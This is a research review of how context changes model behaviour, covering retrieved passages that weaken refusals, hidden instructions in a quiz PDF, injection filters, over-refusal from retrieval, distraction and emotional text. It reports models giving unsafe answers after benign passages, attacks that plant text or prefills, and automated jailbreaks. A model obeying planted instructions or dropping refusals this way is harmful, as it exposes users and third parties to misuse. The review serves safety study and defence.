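Newer models can sometimes detect text that someone else has inserted into their side of a conversation. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text arguing for the opposite of what the model normally preferred on harmless questions, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on their position, and never misidentified its own text as foreign. Mismatched style mainly affected whether a model recognised the insertion, while mismatched preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. When the researchers invented a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 28% of trials without identifying the reply as foreign.

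Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models trust their own reasoning less. If so, it would also make monitoring a model by reading its reasoning less reliable, because this depends on the model acting on that reasoning. Ye also has the impression that models which notice tampering resist injections better, but Wang and colleagues' results give this little support. Across their models, the ability to recognise inserted text had almost no correlation with resisting it (r = 0.08), although they measured resistance to an inserted opinion rather than to a planted command.

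## Harmless reference passages that weaken refusals

A retrieved passage can change what a model does even if it contains no instructions or false statements. Models with safety training usually refuse to help with crimes, but An and colleagues found that many refused less often when a harmful question came with a few paragraphs from Wikipedia. In most cases the paragraphs didn't answer the question.

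### Eleven models with Wikipedia

The 5,592 questions came from nine published collections and covered 16 categories of risk, such as malware, fraud and unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered every question twice, once from its own knowledge and once from the five paragraphs that best matched the question. Most of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the unsafe answers spread from 7 of the categories to all 16. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge alongside the paragraphs made almost no difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

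Wikipedia does describe some dangerous things, so An and colleagues checked whether the paragraphs themselves could have supplied the harmful answers. They had two other models search each set of five paragraphs, and counted a set as unsafe if both models found a harmful answer in at least one paragraph and a manual check confirmed it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows the unsafe-response rates for five of the eleven models.

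| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The last column is an average of the two before it, weighted by how common each kind of set was. For Llama 3 8B:

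0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

Unsafe sets of passages were four times as likely as safe ones to lead to an unsafe answer. But safe sets were about 18 times as common, so about 82% of the unsafe answers (7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points) followed passages that contained no harmful answer.

The manual check removed false alarms but did not catch missed answers, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer. Missed answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because about a quarter of the safe sets would have to contain one, assuming it had the same effect as an answer the checkers found.

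Two models in the table hardly changed, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without safety alignment, already answered many of the questions. Gemma 7B was bad at using documents. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%.

Retrieval also made one kind of attack harder. When An and colleagues optimised jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B without passages and then tried them on the same model with passages, most of them failed.

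### Why the models answered

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages. Some answers put harmless information to a new use, as with the passage on how police track cars. Others drew on the model's training, although the model had been told to use only the passages. The advice on escaping the police did both, since only one of its suggestions came from the passages and the model supplied the rest.

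An and colleagues suspect that the model stopped refusing because of a gap in its safety training. Developers train models to refuse harmful questions that people ask directly, whereas a RAG system prompts them to summarise documents. If the model treats the question as a summarising task, its safety training may not apply, and once it starts to answer, it uses whatever information it has learned.

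They did not test this explanation. They did vary the number of passages, and found that one was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more tended to make it worse. They also tried random passages, but only with harmless questions, so they couldn't tell whether the subject of the passages mattered.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, each with real web pages on the same subject. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 when the model fetched a related page. An unrelated page did not raise the average, which was 1.72.

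Even related pages that argued against or warned about the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B refused to write a piece of disinformation, but wrote it when given a fact-check that debunked the claim. Its answer included two citations that were not on the page.

In two Qwen models, Nawal and colleagues found that nearly 90% of three-word sequences in answers of this kind did not appear on the page. They also measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals. For the larger model, the probability was 92% without a page and 30% with a warning page, but 81% after they replaced the words that referred to the harmful subject. They had chosen cases in which the page had already raised the score, so the fall was expected. The recovery is more informative, and suggests that mentioning the subject caused much of the fall.

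These results suggest that a related passage leads a model to disclose knowledge it already has. They also suggest that the summarising task isn't the only cause, because the models had the same task when the page was unrelated. The task may still contribute, since the average score was 2.44 instead of 2.66 when the models fetched a related page for a harmless request and received the harmful request afterwards.

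Two papers also provide indirect evidence for a gap in training. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studied the reverse situation, a harmless task with harmful text. Several older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, gave harmful responses less than 5% of the time when the researchers told them to check the text's safety first, and considerably more often otherwise. They could detect harmful text but didn't check for it while doing an ordinary task. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that safety training designed for search agents recovered some of the safety they had lost. This would be expected if ordinary safety training didn't cover the task, though the specialised training might help whatever the cause.

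### Passages with the answer and without it

A retriever returns whatever matches best, so An and colleagues could only sort the passages afterwards. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in September, chose the passages themselves. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions:

- no passages
- a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the answer
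- articles on a related subject that did not contain the answer, usually three
- articles on unrelated, harmless subjects such as gardening, also usually three

This produced 6,920 answers, which three safety judges classified. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of the judges flagged it.

All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the article contained the answer. With related articles, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without passages, or fewer, while Phi-4 gave slightly more and Qwen2.5 7B clearly more. The models behaved most safely with unrelated articles.

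The researchers also checked how often a response contained the specific information the question asked for. The table shows this accuracy, which is separate from the unsafe-response rate.

| Model | No passages | With the answer | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
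| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen's accuracy barely rose with related articles, although the judges flagged more of its answers as harmful. An answer can be harmful without matching the reference answer. Qwen refused to answer one question about a chemical weapon when it had no passages. When given related articles, it first wrote that they lacked the information, then gave instructions anyway.

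The benchmark results confirm that tests without retrieval do not reliably predict how a model behaves with it. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without passages and the least safe with either kind of relevant article. Phi-4 was the safest in both settings, consistent with An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it, but the ranking of the other models was less stable.

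An and colleagues earlier wrote that longer contexts increase unsafe behaviour, but in the benchmark a single article did the most harm and three unrelated ones the least, so length alone can't be the cause. They also presented unsafe answers from safe passages as a general weakness of RAG, but in the benchmark it was clear in only one of five models.

The 2025 figures may still be right, because the questions were different. Indira Saravanan and Fraser generated their questions from Wikipedia articles, so each has a specific answer that a related article can lack. They left out requests for harmful content and for specialised advice, such as legal or medical questions. An and colleagues included both, and a model can write a misleading speech or give legal advice from memory, whatever the passages contain. Refusal rates also vary widely between categories. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026),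 which involved no retrieval, GPT-4o declined 20% of requests for specialised advice but 100% of requests in several other categories.

The benchmark and the study of warning pages have three models in common, and their results agree well. Warning pages raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score from 1.97 to 2.90 but did not reliably change the scores of Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the eight models in Nawal and colleagues' study belong to the Qwen family. Their scores rose by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four models, so the overall average of 0.45 describes neither group well.

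### Agents that do their own searching

In the studies above, the model got its passages from a fixed retriever, a given address or the researchers. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let agents search Wikipedia or the web themselves. GPT-4o mini refused 75% of one set of harmful tasks on its own, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the software. Telling agents to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering helped in most cases but rarely restored the original refusal rate. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the models they ran on.

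Refusal rates fell less in larger models. On the same tasks, access to Wikipedia search lowered the refusal rate from 82% to 24% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and from 91% to 70% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". Their evidence comes from an agent running on Llama 3.2 3B. One retrieved document caused most of the loss, and safety fell only a little further when the agent searched four times and retrieved ten documents each time. They then improved the agent's search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents it found on a separate test from 17% to 50%. Safety did not get worse and was often slightly better.

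So the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text mattered little, but these tests never varied its subject. The agent searched for material on the harmful request, so most of what it found was probably related to that request. The benchmark did vary the subject, and the models were safest with unrelated articles, which contradicts the conclusion as Yu and colleagues worded it.

Retrieving a document doesn't seem to weaken refusals unless the document has something to do with the request. The benchmark alone is weaker evidence for this because it told models to answer only from the articles, which could have given them an easy reason to decline when the articles were about gardening. Another test by Nawal and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Six models fetched an unrelated page about bicycles, then received the harmful request with no instruction to use the page. Their average score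 was 1.74, compared with 1.80 without any page.

Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. Retrieved text might make the model treat its task as collecting information, or the instruction to search and answer might compete with the model's safety rules. Both could be part of the cause, but neither depends on the text's subject, so they don't explain why an unrelated page has no effect.

### Refusals, accuracy and harm

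A model can refuse a harmful question because answering would be inappropriate or because it can't find the answer in the passages it was given. Many studies count both as refusals, but the second kind offers no protection once the model is given a more relevant passage. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the two. Without passages, Phi-4 refused one question about causing deaths because such information would be inappropriate. With articles about gardening, it replied that the documents did not mention the subject. Refusals of this second kind generally became more common as the passages became less relevant, so part of the safety with unrelated articles comes from a lack of information. Another model classified the refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 85% of the time.

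A model can also answer an unsafe prompt without doing harm. When asked how to intercept other people's network traffic, Phi-4 replied that this is illegal and explained how to protect a network. A study that measured only refusals would count this answer as a loss of safety. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B refused 98% of a set of unsafe prompts without search and 86 to 88% when it could search, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88 out of 5.

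Conversely, many answers in the benchmark contained exactly the information requested, but the judges did not consider them harmful. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the researchers think the judges should have flagged many of these. In others, the model said the information was for educational purposes only, then gave it in detail. Such a disclaimer may satisfy a judge without making the information less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

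The three judges also disagreed with one another. Each is a model that its developer trained to detect unsafe text. The table shows the share of answers that each judge flagged, averaged over the five models and four conditions.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
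| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

The overall rates look similar despite large underlying differences. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which probably explains why it hardly ever flagged fraud. For fraud questions, the majority vote in effect required the other two judges to agree.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

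κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had flagged answers at random, each at its own overall rate, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. Their actual kappa was 0.66, which means they agreed on about 90% of the answers. ShieldGemma's kappas with these two judges were lower, at 0.47 and 0.48.

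This also affects how we read the earlier study, in which An and colleagues supported their choice of judge by noting that it agreed with another one 85% of the time. If nearly all the answers in that comparison were safe, two judges could agree that often largely by chance. The rise for Llama 3 8B is probably too large to be a judging error, but the exact figure of 9.2% depends on the judge. In the benchmark, all three judges produced broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

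Retrieved text can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studied cases where this happened when some of the retrieved passages were harmful. A test with only harmful questions would give higher scores to models that refuse too readily.

### Newer commercial models

No published test seems to have put the same harmful questions to commercial models released in 2026 both with and without ordinary reference passages. One reason is that researchers risk being banned for running such a test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models because the questions would have violated the companies' terms of service, and they did not want to lose access. They asked researchers inside the companies to run the benchmark and publish the results.

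The nearest evidence comes from somewhat older systems. Nawal and colleagues tested warning pages on six models accessed through commercial services, all from 2025 or earlier. The average score rose by 0.07 for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increases for the first three models may be too small to matter in practice. These averages exclude copyright requests, which most of the models became much more likely to refuse.

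A model that can choose whether to retrieve may also refuse before it reads anything. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request and the address of a relevant page. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21 to 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 93 to 99% when asked to summarise the same page.

A model that doesn't fetch a page can still give a harmful answer. Mistral 7B fetched pages for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but gave harmful answers from memory to 64.5% of the rest. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, also tended to answer from memory when a search tool declined to return results, although the questions there were unanswerable rather than harmful.

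*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) is the most recent comparison, but it tested whole science agents rather than reference passages. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of plain harmful requests on its own and 8.7% inside an agent called DrugAgent. The attack success rate did not rise, though. It was 2.7% without the agent and 1.3% with it.

The results were much worse with an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording the request. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of 50 requests, and on 60% when the model ran inside either of two chemistry agents. With GPT-5.2, one of the agents reduced the rate from 56% to 36%. The researchers ran each jailbreak test only once, and the agents add tools and instructions, so the differences can't be attributed to retrieved text.

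## Stray instructions and irrelevant passages

Instructions written for human readers and text irrelevant to the user's question can both change a model's answer. Both appear in ordinary documents that don't come from an attacker or accompany a harmful question, which are most of the documents a model reads.

### A quiz with a sixth problem

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a small experiment with two assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Howard prepared an algebra quiz as a PDF file in two versions. Quiz A, the control, had five problems, an example marked as ungraded, and an optional challenge. Quiz B looked the same on the page. But a PDF can also hold machine-readable text, which software extracts separately from what a person sees, and in Quiz B this text contained some additions:

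- a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation
- a request that any AI solver name its provider and version
- a request involving a cryptographic signature
- a line borrowed from *The Shining*

The hidden text also reversed the order of two of the visible questions. Each assistant received each version in a fresh session, with the same request for a complete worked answer sheet.

With Quiz A, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With Quiz B, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude noted on its answer sheet that this problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and said it was there for completeness. Codex noted the same discrepancy on its own sheet and wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions". Neither assistant followed the signature request, repeated the film line or visibly named its model,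 and both answered the questions in the printed order.

Howard ran each combination once, so the experiment produced only four answer sheets and can't give a failure rate. It is still a useful hard case, because the hidden text added to the work the assistants did even though nobody lost any data, the algebra was right, and both assistants disclosed what they had found.

Whether the user would have wanted the sixth answer depends on why the hidden problem was there. If it was left over from an earlier draft, a teacher preparing an answer sheet would have to delete the extra answer. If a teacher had hidden it to catch homework done by AI, as some employers do in job advertisements, the answer would reveal that the student had used AI. But a blind user whose screen reader relies on the file's text might have heard six problems and expected six answers. The assistants couldn't know which was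 the case, so the best response was probably to solve the five visible problems, mention the sixth, and offer to solve it too. Solving it anyway did little harm here, but with a shopping list and a credit card, an assistant with the same habit could buy things the user didn't want.

### When a document may set the task

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model may use untrusted text as information but should not obey instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same ideal and adds that such text should not be able to change the model's permissions or its rules for using tools. Anthropic still wants Claude to consider the instructions in a shared email when deciding what its user would want.

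The ideal is clear when the user wants a summary, but it is harder to apply to a quiz, a form or a recipe, because the user's request makes no sense unless the document supplies some of the goals. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a form wants it to follow the form's instructions. A more workable rule is that a document may supply the details of a task the user has set, but may not add a different task or grant new permissions. Under this rule, the assistant clearly should not follow the signature request in Quiz B. The sixth problem is harder to judge because it is exactly the kind of work the user requested.

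Some documents exist only to give instructions, such as the context files programmers write to tell coding agents how to work on a project. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 snapshots of such files, an average of 24 each. It is often hard to tell whether an agent obeys them. In a hand-checked sample, 48.9% of the explicit and actionable instructions failed a test of whether compliance could be observed.

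A request in an ordinary email, such as "Please reply by Friday", is addressed to the user rather than to the assistant reading it. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether the user wants the inbox summarised or answered. An assistant that replied when asked only for a summary would be making a mistake, even though no attacker was involved.

Standard security tests reveal little about such cases. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that these tests rarely include harmless instructions in outside text, so a defence can get a high score by ignoring every instruction it finds there. The separation test that *ASIDE* describes is also limited, because the instructions it adds are always unrelated to the task.

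Li and colleagues built 60 tasks in which an agent must follow at least one helpful instruction that does not come from the user, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Without any attack or defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%, so both models could often follow such instructions. When the researchers planted malicious instructions, the attacks succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o and 12% against Claude.

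Two filters that screen outside text for injections reduced GPT-4o's completion rate to 0% and 10%, even with no attack. The researchers attribute this to the filters' failure to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The filters may also discard a tool's entire output when they detect an injection, as another filter in the study does. The agent would then lose the facts on the page along with the instruction, which may explain some of the drop.

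The agents in this study often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This made the tasks measurable, but asking would often be the best option when an agent can't tell whose wishes an instruction represents.

### Sentences that have nothing to do with the question

Text can affect a model even when it contains no instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, which sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did self-consistency, in which the model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is used.

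In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied where models' solutions go wrong. They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of the required steps, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained. The irrelevant material made models choose wrong steps and calculate less accurately.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them questions from 11 existing tests, either alone or with one of three additions: a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a "hard negative", a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows scores for three of the models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and MuSiQue,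 a test of factual questions that each require several pieces of information.

| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
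| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

Random text usually lowered the two larger models' scores by a few points, though gpt-oss-120b lost more on MuSiQue. The hard negatives lowered Gemini's scores far more on factual questions than on mathematics. A fall from 87.3 to 37.4 looks more like the effect of a false document than of an irrelevant one, and a passage written to resemble a factual question could easily suggest a wrong answer. The random documents and chats are therefore a better measure of distraction alone.

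The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", also needs some care, because it comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and from a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. One of this model's scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop would be about 45%. On a test of social bias, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives, but only to 90.0 with a random document. Lee and colleagues cite the larger fall as evidence that random text is enough to make models misaligned.

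### Long contexts

The tens of thousands of words that an agent may collect during a task are a bigger problem than a few stray sentences. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare before problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 74.5% to 67.8%. Both models also reasoned much less, with gpt-oss-120b's average falling from 24,180 tokens of reasoning to 11,876.

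Replacing the Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs gave almost the same results, 63.5% and 68.0%. The subject of the added text made no visible difference here, but in the studies of refusals, related passages weakened safety and random ones generally didn't.

Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, as the added text became more similar to the question. This need not contradict the finding that long inputs shorten reasoning, because that finding concerns length rather than similarity. In Lee and colleagues' data, longer distractors also went with slightly shorter outputs. A model may spend extra effort checking a passage that looks useful, and less effort overall when its context is very long.

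Models can answer less accurately when the input is long, even if they can find the relevant material in it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by asking models to recite that material word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

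In the next experiment, blank space replaced the essays used as filler. The two small open models still lost accuracy on every task. Accuracy changed less in larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

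### Attention spread thin

One explanation for both kinds of loss concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights add up to 1, so additional text takes weight from the text that matters. Suppose one useful token has a score of 8 and the others have a score of 0. Among 1,000 useless tokens, the useful one gets a weight of 2,981 / (2,981 + 1,000), or about 75%. Among 30,000, it gets about 9%. Real models compute many sets of weights at once and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so their accuracy need not fall nearly this fast.

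Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant statistics added, and found that the model paid much more attention to the statistics when it got the answer wrong. This attention may not have caused the errors, since difficulty with a problem could itself make the model pay more attention to the irrelevant part.

Another test by Du and colleagues provides the best evidence that attention can't be the whole explanation. They masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, though it still took up space between the relevant material and the question. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in points, with 30,000 masked tokens.

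| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that input length is harmful in itself. They link this to earlier research which found that training leaves models biased towards some positions in the text. But the masked filler also increased the distance between the material and the question, which could explain the result. In a separate test, they kept the material and question together and put blank space in front of them. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%, but the model could attend to the blanks. Each test rules out only one of these explanations, so distance and attention to the blanks could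 together account for the losses without any further effect of length.

Whatever the cause, it helps to have the model first copy out the relevant material and then answer from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant material.

### The habit of using everything

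The other explanation is that models learn from their training data to treat whatever they receive as relevant. A school arithmetic problem normally contains only the numbers needed to solve it, and people who paste a document into a chat usually have a reason.

Shi and colleagues found that a warning helps, which fits this explanation because the warning contradicts the assumption without removing any text. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, including on problems unlike those in the training. That also fits, although such training might help whatever the original cause.

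The results for newer models are more mixed. Lee and colleagues found that a prompt meant to help models find and use information in a large body of text rarely made them more robust, and that training on example answers usually made them worse. Rewarding correct answers worked better. With hard negatives, it raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 31.5, and a further reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. If the main problem were that models assume the text they are given is relevant, one might expect the second reward, which targets that assumption directly, to account for more of the improvement.

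Using text that doesn't contain the answer is also useful. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B an unfinished sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, and the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that the main language in Russia is Russian, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence contained no information about Argentina, but it indicated that the answer should be a language. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the model's score for the correct word. Training a model to disregard everything that doesn't contain the answer would prevent that small drop, but the model would also stop using helpful context like the sentence about Russia.

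## Emotional stories, articles and case notes in the context

Many documents a model reads come from people who were angry, frightened or grieving, or who disliked the person they were writing about. Such feelings can change a model's answer even if the writer never thought about models. Here, an effect is excessive if it changes the answer more than the facts in the text justify, without anyone attacking the model. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, warn that this risk is easy to overlook because much of the existing research concerns malicious prompts.

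### When emotion is evidence

A model should often take the emotion in a document into account. Doctors need to know, for example, that a patient is in too much pain to sleep or is terrified of an operation. Suppose the shoe shop's retriever returns a furious review by the customer who had trouble sending back worn boots. If someone asks whether buyers like the returns service, the fury is part of the answer. It should not affect the answer to how many days a customer has to return shoes. If someone asks whether the shop is easy to deal with, the review should count as one customer's bad experience, however strongly the customer words it.

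To detect an excessive effect, a researcher has to change the tone of a text, keep its facts the same, and see whether the answer changes. This is difficult because almost any rewording also changes the information a little. The problem mostly disappears when the emotional text is unrelated to the task, because then none of its facts should affect the answer.

### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

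In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read stories of traumatic events and then fill in a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's anxiety. GPT-4 rated the questionnaire's 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4 according to its "current state", so the total could range from 20 to 80. In people, a score of up to 37 usually counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more as high anxiety.

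The stories were about 300 words long and written in the first person. They described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and a military experience. In some tests, a relaxation exercise of about the same length followed the story.

| Text before each statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

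The accident story raised the score least, to 61.6, and the military story raised it most, to 77.2. The most effective exercise was one GPT-4 had written for chatbots. A neutral text about legislatures with two chambers raised the score less than any story did, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any exercise did.

These results show that a story in the context strongly affects how GPT-4 fills in the form, and that the story's content matters. They don't show that the model feels anything, and Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor. They also don't show a lasting mood, because the researchers sent each statement in a separate request, repeating the story each time, and GPT-4 never saw its earlier answers.

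GPT-4 may have answered the questionnaire as the narrator. Someone who has just described being ambushed is probably tense, and a careful reader filling in the form for that person would give a high score. In that case, the score accurately reflects the story and isn't excessive. The questionnaire can't distinguish this from a change that would also affect other work, such as giving medical advice. Researchers have to give the model another task to find out.

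### Prejudice and grocery shopping

*ChatGPT on the Couch?* (UZH News), the University of Zurich's announcement of the study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, states that negative content makes ChatGPT behave in a more racist or sexist way. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not test this but cite *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023), which tested six models that are now long out of date.

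One of the test questions described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride by phone, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using it. The question gave no clue, so the unbiased answer was that nobody could tell, and choosing either person counted as bias. Each question came after a text about something that causes anxiety, a neutral text stating a fact, or no text.

Both kinds of text roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text, after adjusting for each text's score on an anxiety questionnaire. A higher score was associated with a small further increase in those odds. Much of the effect could therefore be the distraction that any added text can cause.

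The link with the score was also missing in two of the six models, including GPT-4. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that both had seen the test questions in training, and OpenAI confirmed this for GPT-4 in its report on the model. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a traumatic story makes GPT-4 in particular more prejudiced.

*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* later tested how such stories affect what agents buy. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shopped for groceries on budgets of $27, $54 or $108, before and after reading traumatic stories. The researchers rated the nutritional quality of each basket with a "Basket Health Score". Over 2,250 runs, the stories consistently lowered this score, by 0.081 to 0.126 depending on the setting.

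The study also reports the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

The values of d were between −1.07 and −2.05, and researchers usually call anything beyond 0.8 in either direction large. But d measures the change relative to the variation between baskets, so a large d doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on someone's health. The reported figures imply a spread of only about 0.04 to 0.12, so even a modest change in the shopping could produce a large d.

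A story about a car accident has no bearing on which groceries are healthy, so this looks like an excessive effect on something users care about. It is less clear that the fear in the stories caused it. Comparing behaviour before and after a story can't separate the effect of its emotion from the effect of adding any text. The agents may also have been imitating how a shaken narrator would shop, which would serve the user poorly but wouldn't require anything like anxiety.

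### Factual questions about angry passages

Tone is harder to isolate when the emotional text also contains the answer. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) tested models on passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. They sorted the passages into nine tones and collected 1,600 questions for each. The questions were neutral and factual, such as why horses without shoes can't chase guanacos (the plains are stony).

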